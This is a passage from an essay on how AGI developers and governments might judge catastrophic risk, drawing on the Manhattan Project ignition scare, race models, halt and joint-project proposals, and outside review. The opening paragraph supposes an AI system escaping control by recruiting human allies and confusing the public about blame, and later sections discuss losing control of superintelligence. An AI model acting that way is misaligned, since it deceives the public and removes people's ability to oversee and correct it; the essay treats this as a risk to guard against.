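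Nobody could have put out the fire once the air had started to burn, but people might notice that they were losing control of an AI system while they still had time to act. Christiano is not confident that they would. He told his audience that such a system could recruit human allies and confuse the public about whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame.

### Could this fear dissolve too?

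Sceptics of AI takeover can also cite the ignition story. A brilliant physicist described how a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a colleague checked the numbers, and the danger disappeared. Better measurements later made ignition look even less likely. Perhaps the arguments about AI takeover also leave out some large obstacle. Taking over the world or killing everyone may be much harder in practice than on paper, and many people would be trying to prevent it.

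Genetic engineering is probably a better example for AGI developers, because biologists in the 1970s also had no theory that could settle whether their work was safe. AI Impacts reports that a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to some experiments in 1974. A conference the next year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which the authorities relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but had "no data as a basis for deciding" and had been sensible to be cautious.

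How much reassurance should a record like this give? Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries to work it out. He counts past inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has wiped out humanity, and uses a standard statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n harmless cases, the rule gives the next one a risk of

0.5 / (n + 1).

Seven harmless cases give about 6% and eighty give about 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. After adding other comparisons, such as the fate of animal species after humans arrived, he estimates a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in six that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. He calls the exercise rough, and his choice of comparisons is open to argument. Still, most of them do not support a chance of doom above 50%, which counts against the view that doom is nearly certain.

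They don't support complacency either. His lowest figure is more than 30 times Compton's limit. From a record of false alarms alone, the rule would reach that limit only after about 167,000 threatening inventions had all turned out harmless. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone.

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* treats the physicists' care as a standard AI developers will have to exceed, partly because Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite it. Sceptics who cite the same care as a reason to relax have to explain what the equivalent of Bethe's calculation is for AGI. Teller's colleagues dismissed his idea because of that calculation, not because earlier scares had come to nothing.

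## How would a state-backed AGI project weigh the risk?

A government building AGI today would have no equivalent of Bethe's calculation. Its officials would have to weigh a disputed risk of catastrophe against their fear of what a rival might do if they stopped, and that fear could influence their decision more than the risk does.

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to be running a project to build AGI. But advisers and researchers have proposed several, and the United States has a large AI-for-science programme. American officials have also secretly asked companies to hold back one kind of AI research.

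### What exists and what people have proposed

The best-known proposal for a national project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024 was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority. It expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

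The existing US government programme closest to a state-backed AGI project is the Genesis Mission, under the Department of Energy, which also oversees Los Alamos. The department describes it as an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform" (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025). The programme had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026). The programme's head, Darío Gil, talks of an "Internet of Science" and disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to pay for it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

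The department writes that these projects advance "Super Intelligence", but President Trump has tried to rebrand all AI with that term, so it means less than it seems to. The Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific problems, and it matters here mainly because it already brings the companies closest to AGI into a government programme.

In October 2026 Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America ahead. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its members. The week before, Trump had announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would in effect regulate themselves. If this group ever oversaw a national AGI project,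 an intelligence chief would advise the president on whether the risk was worth taking.

Other people want states to build AGI together. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium would make one international body the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Others want everyone to halt development. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

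### The secret pause in code-breaking research

The government's recent dealings with AI companies over encryption give some idea of how it might handle a dangerous result. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the discussions began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

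In December, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, added that Google had stopped in November and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

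In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and they defended the research on the grounds that people come to trust a code after others have repeatedly failed to break it. They also argued that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

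Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, was more willing to defer to the government. He said on a podcast that officials were right to decide "who sees what when".

A clearance rule could repeat the mistake Bush and Conant made when they at first kept the Berkeley results from the foreign-born Fermi and Wigner. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that requiring clearances would probably stop the companies' foreign staff from continuing research, even on work they wrote themselves. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, doubts that the rule would keep anything from rivals: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some experts put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind the American ones, and Anthropic's researchers had by then been waiting for around two months.

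VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". It shows that officials and companies can slow a line of research because of a danger that is still theoretical. There was also a case for controlling when the news came out, since bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value after the NSA's public warning.

The pause the NSA asked for is weaker evidence about how a government would treat its own AGI project. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work, so the pause protected America's lead as well as the public, whereas pausing AGI might give up that lead. The NSA was also asking other people to stop, and nothing suggests that it stopped its own code-breaking. Soghoian complains that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Officials running an AGI project would have the same conflict of interest, because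 they would be judging the danger of something they wanted.

VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that nobody has explained why it keeps this quiet. If he is right, officials are already deciding in secret which AI systems are too dangerous.

### A simple rule for going ahead

The rule below is an illustration, and no government is known to use it. It extends the wartime inequalities from earlier sections and redefines some of the symbols.

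- p is the chance that one's own project causes a catastrophe.
- q is the chance that a rival goes ahead if one stops.
- p′ is the chance that the rival's project causes a catastrophe.
- r is how bad the rival's success would be, as a fraction of how bad a catastrophe would be.

Ignoring the benefits of AGI, and assuming that whoever succeeds first ends the race, going ahead looks better when

p < q × (p′ + (1 − p′) × r).

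The left side is the expected harm from going ahead. The right side is the expected harm from stopping, after which the rival may do nothing, cause a catastrophe or succeed.

| q | p′ | r | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

In the top row, a government thinks its rival will probably go ahead and has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. It should accept a risk of up to 19% from its own project. If it thinks the rival will probably stop too, the limit falls to 2.4%, which is still 8,000 times Compton's limit.

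Most of the 19% comes from fear of the rival's carelessness. A government indifferent to who won would still accept a 16% risk. If the rival became as careful as in the fourth row, the limit would fall to 5.5%, so helping a rival with safety also weakens the argument for taking risks at home. The last row shows how officials who think defeat is as bad as the end of the world can justify almost any risk.

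Assuming that Germany had an even chance of building a bomb if the Americans stopped, and that a German bomb posed no danger to the atmosphere, Compton's limit of three in a million implies an r of about six in a million. He would have had to think the end of humanity about 170,000 times worse than a Nazi victory. In fact, a German bomb would have carried the same risk as an American one, which lowers the implied r to about three in a million. Under the first set of assumptions, someone who put r at one in a thousand would have accepted a risk of one in 2,000. So either Compton cared far more about human survival than about anything else, or he simply thought that nobody should take a bigger risk, whatever the danger from Germany.

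Compton's kind of limit has the advantage of capping the acceptable risk, which the rule does not do. If q is 1 and both projects are equally dangerous, going ahead looks better under the rule at any risk short of certainty, provided the government even slightly prefers to win. An official who is sure that the rival will not stop can therefore use the rule to defend a 50% or even 90% chance of catastrophe.

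This depends heavily on q, which officials are badly placed to judge. The Allies overestimated the German bomb project until 1944. Two governments could also persuade themselves to race if each took the other's preparations as proof that it would never stop.

### Why do competitors skimp on safety?

The rule treats p as fixed, but developers can lower it by being more careful, which takes time. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of a race on how careful developers choose to be.

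In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays the same role as r in the rule above.

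The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

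s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for this and some other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
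| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in all of these cases and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for precautions. A team that knows it is weak also has a reason to take more risk.

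Risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 67% to 23% if everyone's capability is public, and to 8% if each team knows only its own.

The percentages themselves deserve little trust. The formula for teams that know only their own capability gives a one-in-three risk with two teams and μ = 1 even at zero enmity, when neither team gains anything by winning. The model also leaves out every motive except rivalry. The Trinity team had no competitor close behind in July 1945 and still kept to a diplomatic deadline, so a project with a large lead will not necessarily use it to improve safety.

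Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge into joint projects. Merging reduces the number of teams and the enmity between them.

### Does racing make sense on its own terms?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if its supporters are right about what is at stake. Supporters usually assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even another country's nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and identify three dangers that follow from them.

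The earliest risk is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have good reason to attack it before then, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. They might hold back if they had not grasped what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no reason to race them. They might not notice the project, but something that size would be very hard to hide. Or they might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. Good security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

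If the project survived, its makers might lose control of a system that could defeat the world's armies, including their own. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if the racers are right to expect a decisive lead. Such a lead requires extremely fast progress, because rivals could keep up with slower progress, and that speed leaves very little time to develop new ways of controlling the system.

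Even a system that stayed under control could give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. An American victory in the AGI race might then end the democracy it was meant to protect.

In their worked example, which fits the rule above, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. The leaders consider Chinese success as bad as human extinction, so r is 1 and the limit is q, or 20%. The 10% risk is below that limit, so they go ahead. If they thought Chinese success only a twentieth as bad, and Chinese failure 20% likely, the limit would drop to just under 5% and they would stop.

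The example leaves out war and a domestic seizure of power. If each added a 10% chance of something equally bad, the chance of avoiding all three dangers would be 0.9³, or 73%. The total risk would then be 27%, which would exceed the limit even for leaders who saw defeat as the end of the world.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. It is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, both sides score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x can expect 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing. Holding back is better whenever x is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still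 give a state enough confidence to hold back.

That result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects to keep control of superintelligence and use it well will give racing alone a high value. The decision rule has the same weakness, because it ignores the benefits of success. At r = 0.05, a state that valued its own success as much as it feared its rival's would go ahead at any risk below about 5%, even if it were certain that the rival had stopped.

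### What can the racers reply?

Dario Amodei and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that democracies should build superintelligence first. On this view, authoritarian states will pursue it even if they sign an agreement not to, so a democracy that trusts such an agreement risks permanent defeat.

Advocates of racing also often argue that a lead gives a government time to work on safety. The decision rule offers only two choices, proceeding or stopping, but a government in the lead can also delay. Suppose its own risk is 15% and its rival is the one in the table's top row, so that the expected harm if the rival gets there first is 24%. A delay that gave the rival a 10% chance of winning would be worth it if the extra time cut the government's own risk to below 14%. On these numbers, even a small reduction in risk justifies giving up some of the lead. But the leader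 has to know how far ahead it is and actually slow down, and a lead of 90 days would not give it much time.

Doubts about verification are harder to answer. Katzke and Futerman expect that satellites and other intelligence could spot the enormous data centres that superintelligence would require, with whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips as a backup. They concede that better algorithms, or ways to spread training across many sites, could make cheating much harder to detect. Chip prices and algorithms will also keep changing during negotiations.

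Their argument also applies better to superintelligence than to AGI. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because the military and civilian uses look alike and everyone will want the civilian ones. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would stand out, and no economy depends on it yet. But AGI that could do any remote worker's job would be useful in almost every office. A country could gain a great deal from using AGI throughout its economy, even without gaining a decisive military advantage, so it would have more to lose by agreeing to a halt.

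Both sides of this argument assume that governments are rational and well informed, which is a lot to assume when the risk is in dispute. A leader who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand may see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe.

### What changes if alignment is hard?

Suppose making superintelligence safe is so difficult that no amount of care a project could take would bring the risk down to a few percent. The rival would face the same problem, so p and p′ would both be high and roughly equal. With r at 0.05, the rule would favour going ahead only if the government had at least the following confidence that its rival would do so.

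| Risk of catastrophe, whoever builds it | Lowest q that justifies going ahead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

If alignment is hard and everyone knows it, racing makes sense only to a government that is almost sure its rival will race. That should make an agreement easier to reach. But if one government puts the risk at 50% and the other at 1%, the second will race even if it only modestly suspects that the first will, and the first will know this. Each government therefore has a strong reason to convince the other that the danger is real, which is difficult if its evidence is secret.

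The Armstrong model also needs adjusting because it assumes that a team can always reach full safety by going slowly enough. Merging the teams removes the incentive to skimp on safety, but a single careful project could still fail if nobody knows how to align the system.

#### The case for a joint project

A joint project would bring the most likely rivals into one organisation. If that lowered q from 0.8 to 0.1, the limit in the earlier example would fall from 19% to 2.4%, and the project's leaders could no longer defend a large risk by pointing to a competitor. They could take as long as they needed and share every alignment result without giving a rival an advantage. Members would expect a share of the benefits, so they would have less reason to cheat. No single government would control the result, which would reduce the danger of one group seizing power.

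Scientists from countries that distrust each other would probably be good at finding each other's mistakes. Even as allies, the British and Americans caught serious errors in each other's wartime work.

However, a joint project might employ nearly everyone who understood its systems well enough to criticise them. It would also have a budget, thousands of staff and the prestige of several governments committed to finishing. At Los Alamos, q fell to almost nothing when Germany surrendered, yet the work sped up and nobody is known to have reconsidered the risk. A project should accept less risk after losing a rival, but its leaders may not notice this, or may find another reason to continue. If alignment is hard, the right decision for a joint project might be never to launch the system it was set up to build.

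A joint project would also create some new dangers. States outside it might still race to build AGI. An attacker or thief would have a single target. And if the members fell out and left, each would know much more about how to build AGI than when it joined.

#### The case for a halt

With a halt in force, nobody has to decide whether to launch, so a mistaken risk estimate cannot lead to a catastrophe. This is a considerable advantage when experts cannot agree whether the risk is 1% or 50%. No large organisation would depend on a favourable risk estimate either. Inspectors would also have an easier job, since detecting a forbidden data centre is much simpler than confirming that a permitted AI system is safe.

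Supporters of a halt disagree about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think that states which understood the danger would rarely want to cheat, and that the obvious prospect of conflict might deter any that did.

The main difficulty is that a halt has to last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. At 1% a year, that would rise to 82%. The yearly risk would probably grow, because better chips and algorithms would bring AGI within reach of more countries and make a secret project easier to hide. If the halt did collapse, states would resume the race with better hardware than when they stopped. During the halt, alignment researchers would have only older, weaker systems to study, and what they learned might not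 carry over to stronger ones.

#### Which looks safer?

A rough comparison needs four numbers. Let L be the chance that a joint project eventually launches, and J the risk of catastrophe if it does. Let B be the chance that a halt breaks down before researchers solve alignment, and R the risk from the race that follows. The halt is safer if

B × R < L × J.

Suppose a race would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and a joint project, being more careful, 20%. If the joint project were sure to launch, a halt would be safer as long as its chance of breaking down was below 40%. If that chance were 5% a year, researchers would have about ten years to solve alignment. If the joint project had only a one-in-four chance of launching something so dangerous, the halt's total chance of breaking down would have to stay below 10%, which would give researchers about two years.

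The choice between a halt and a joint project depends largely on whether the project would refuse to launch. If alignment is hard, a halt looks safer at first, because there is little reason to trust an organisation built to finish AGI to decide against launching it. The case for a halt weakens the longer alignment takes, because the halt has more years to fail.

States could also combine the two, by halting frontier development and running a joint laboratory that studied alignment in existing systems but had no mandate to build AGI. That would keep the international reviewers, but they would not be working toward a launch date. The staff would still learn things useful for building AGI, though, and a government that left the agreement could assign its staff to build it.

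## What checks would make such a judgment more reliable?

Whoever builds AGI will have to judge whether each step is safe enough, a kind of judgment the wartime physicists made under poor conditions. Compton is not known to have named a limit on acceptable risk until fourteen years after the Trinity test. The few people who had followed the ignition calculation worked for the project, and nobody had the job of reopening the question when Germany surrendered. Critics of the bomb project and of later particle colliders have proposed remedies for most of these weaknesses, and some could work even in a secret project.

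### Fixing the limit first

Kent wants people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual one, and wants serious research on whether an experiment meets that limit to start long before the experiment is due to run. Setting the limit first matters because someone who already knows the actual risk can choose a limit to fit it, as Compton may have done. The Brookhaven committee called its bounds comfortable without first deciding what level of risk would be too high. Kent warns that the public may reasonably take such arguments for public relations.

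He also objects that a group of theoretical physicists and administrators chose the criteria at Brookhaven. He would bring in professional risk analysts and representatives of the public. He doubts they would all agree on one number, and would accept a published range of carefully argued opinions instead. Such a range is much weaker than a rule, but an official could at least have compared Brookhaven's bounds with it.

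A risk limit is easy to set even in a secret project, since an official can write it in one line and leave a copy with someone outside. If Bush and Conant had set one in 1942, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely their argument was to be wrong. But the same officials could have loosened the limit in July 1945, when keeping to it might have delayed the test until after the Potsdam Conference.

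### Paying someone to disagree

Ord suggests two ways to improve a calculation that outsiders cannot see. A "red team" would have made the strongest case it could against the bomb, arguing that the air could burn, that ignition had not been ruled out, or that even a small remaining chance was too much. A separate team of physicists would have analysed the problem independently to see whether they thought it safe for the same reasons as Bethe. Both teams could have held security clearances. Suitable people were available, since Compton had already got permission to show the Berkeley results to Fermi, Wigner and Allison.

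The collider debates suggest that a second team finds mistakes even when it agrees with the first team's conclusion. The Brookhaven and CERN groups both thought RHIC was safe, yet Johnson notes that each pointed out substantial weaknesses in the other's analysis. Johnson, a law professor, later asked Kent about a figure in Kent's critique, and Kent found that he had misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two. The error had survived publication in a journal.

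Extra reviewers help much less if they are all likely to miss the same errors. In 2007, a magnet unit for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) exploded during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed a very simple balance of forces, which had also been missed in four engineering reviews.

In the earlier example of argument error, a 1% chance of a serious flaw and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if there was one gave a risk of ten in a million, about three times Compton's limit. A second team that caught 80% of flaws would cut the risk to two in a million, which is within the limit. But if no physicist of the time could have seen half of the possible flaws, the same team would cut it only to six in a million, and adding more similar teams could never get it below five in a million. A second team should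 therefore differ from the first in training and methods as well as in membership.

Reviewers also need to agree on what caution means. When Szilard and Fermi argued in 1939 about whether a chain reaction was possible, Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety. AI researchers considered it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety researchers considered it conservative to assume that it would be faster. LA-602 was conservative in Szilard's sense, as a red team's analysis needs to be.

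### Finding reviewers with nothing to lose

A red team inside the project still depends on the project for its pay and its next job. Johnson argues that an agency should not decide whether its own experiment is too dangerous, just as a judge may not hear a case involving a company he partly owns. He thinks honest scientists can still choose badly because of moral hazard, the tendency to take too much risk when you get the benefit and others bear much of the harm. Physicists who destroyed the Earth would die too, but they stand to gain a discovery and a career, which most of the other people at risk do not.

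Loyalty adds to the problem. Samuel Goudsmit, who ran Brookhaven's physics department in the 1950s, wrote that he would deny use of its accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist he was. A physicist would have needed some courage to tell Goudsmit that the accelerator might be dangerous.

An even better example is Compton's decision in December 1942 to let Fermi start the first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. Compton knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster, but he chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Hutchins. He later explained that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no, "And this answer would have been wrong." The reactor worked safely, but Compton had left out a reviewer because he expected an objection,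 in the same year that Oppenheimer brought him the news about the atmosphere.

CERN's reviews of the LHC show how hard it is to find reviewers with no ties, and how much publication can make up for this. The main fear was that the collider would make a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson traces how the safety argument kept changing. Physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theorists expect but nobody has observed. The next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned a safety argument that did not depend on Hawking radiation.

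The new argument relied on cosmic rays. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times. As with strangelets, the comparison had a gap because of differences in speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the collider might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap with white dwarfs, stars so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson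 reports that the argument depended on eight particular stars.

CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review, and four of its five authors, including Mangano, worked in CERN's own theory division. Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. He and Mangano also gave their paper to the safety group before other scientists could see it. CERN then got a second opinion from its Scientific Policy Committee, which CERN describes as 20 independent external scientists. Five of them, one a Nobel laureate, examined the work in detail and endorsed it in full in the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*.

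The five were physicists too, and by CERN's own count, half the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research. Even Kent thanks CERN for financial support in the paper that criticises CERN's theorists. John Ellis, who is listed first on the 2008 review, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. That may well be true, but a reviewer who is sure of the answer is less likely to look hard for a mistake.

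Still, the argument improved greatly between 2003 and 2008 because people could criticize it in public. Shortly before the LHC was due to start, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger remained, and Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points. A secret project would lose all such public criticism. A red team would replace only a small part of it, because the people who find gaps are often ones nobody would have thought to ask.

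Johnson would let judges make the final decision. He thinks they could assess a safety argument without following all the physics, by asking whether the people making it seemed hasty or self-interested, how new the underlying theory was and how many steps the argument had. American courts have sometimes acted on unlikely dangers. In 1946 an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up the ground beneath a railway, although it accepted that an accident was not very likely.

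Courts have been much more timid about weapons. In 1987 another appeals court rejected claims for radiation injuries from nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It thought courts were "ill-equipped" to evaluate officials' safety decisions and feared that doing so would hamper future tests. Secrecy is also an obstacle, because nobody can sue over a danger they have never heard of. The United States has a court that considers surveillance requests in secret, and a similar one could review an AGI project. But it would need a lawyer assigned to argue against the government, or it would hear only the project's side.

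### Who can stop the work?

Reviewers who can only advise leave the decision to the people who want to go ahead. Joseph Hoffman's decision not to evacuate anyone after the Trinity test suggests that giving someone the power to stop them is not enough either.

Biologists did better in the 1970s, when they paused some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that the altered bacterium might infect laboratory workers, and Berg put off the experiment because he could not be certain they would be safe. In July 1974 he and others published a letter in *Science* asking all scientists to pause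 such work. They all complied, although many protested.

Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules matched the precautions to the type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

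Nobody knew the probability that recombinant DNA research would cause an epidemic, but researchers could instead measure how many bacteria survived. Congress passed no law on the subject, but the NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. It relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had by then done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. The episode shows that competing scientists can stop for a while without losing much, and that strict rules can be loosened later. It doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster, because the experiments were probably harmless anyway.

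The pause on recombinant DNA experiments depended on openness. Biologists who wanted credit for an experiment had to publish it, so cheating would have been pointless. Governments could cheat more easily. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme in breach of it. A state-backed AGI project would be more like that programme than like Berg's laboratory.

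Agreements also fail when they leave somebody out. Ord notes that if several groups can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. He recommends that they pool their estimates and act on the median, or vote. Szilard, Teller and Fermi did roughly this in March 1939 to decide whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but he was outvoted and accepted the result. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France had no part in the vote and published that spring.

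### What AI companies and governments have so far

The leading AI companies have written safety frameworks that work a little like the recombinant DNA rules. A company names dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it will need once a model has them. This fixes a limit in advance, as Kent wanted, and researchers can test for at least some of the abilities. But the company sets the limit and runs most of the tests. It can also loosen the limit under pressure from competitors, which is when the limit is most needed. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

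Some laws now require companies to assess catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, the largest developers must publish their approach to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it would probably not cover a secret government project.

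The most detailed recent proposal comes from Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He followed this in November with principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers work. The bomb was different in this respect, since no amount of care at Los Alamos could have changed how nitrogen behaves.

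*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Amodei would also give the government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

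| Measure | What it would have mended in 1942–45 | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Required risk assessment | No known written argument that outsiders could check before the test | The project judges itself |
| Outside testing | Few people saw the calculation | Tests may miss what a model does later |
| Evaluators inside the laboratory | Officials like Compton relied on reassurance | Evaluators may grow loyal to their hosts |
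| Government power to block training | Nobody outside the project could stop it | No check on a government's own project |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | A diplomatic deadline fixed the date | Little use without a way to settle the question |

Evaluators inside the laboratory look like the most useful of these checks for a secret project, because they could hold clearances and still report to someone outside it. The power to block training is a good check on a company, but in a state-backed project the government would be deciding whether to block its own work, so a legislature or a court would have to hold that power instead. In a joint project, each member state could have a veto, so that the most worried government, rather than the most optimistic, decided whether training went ahead.

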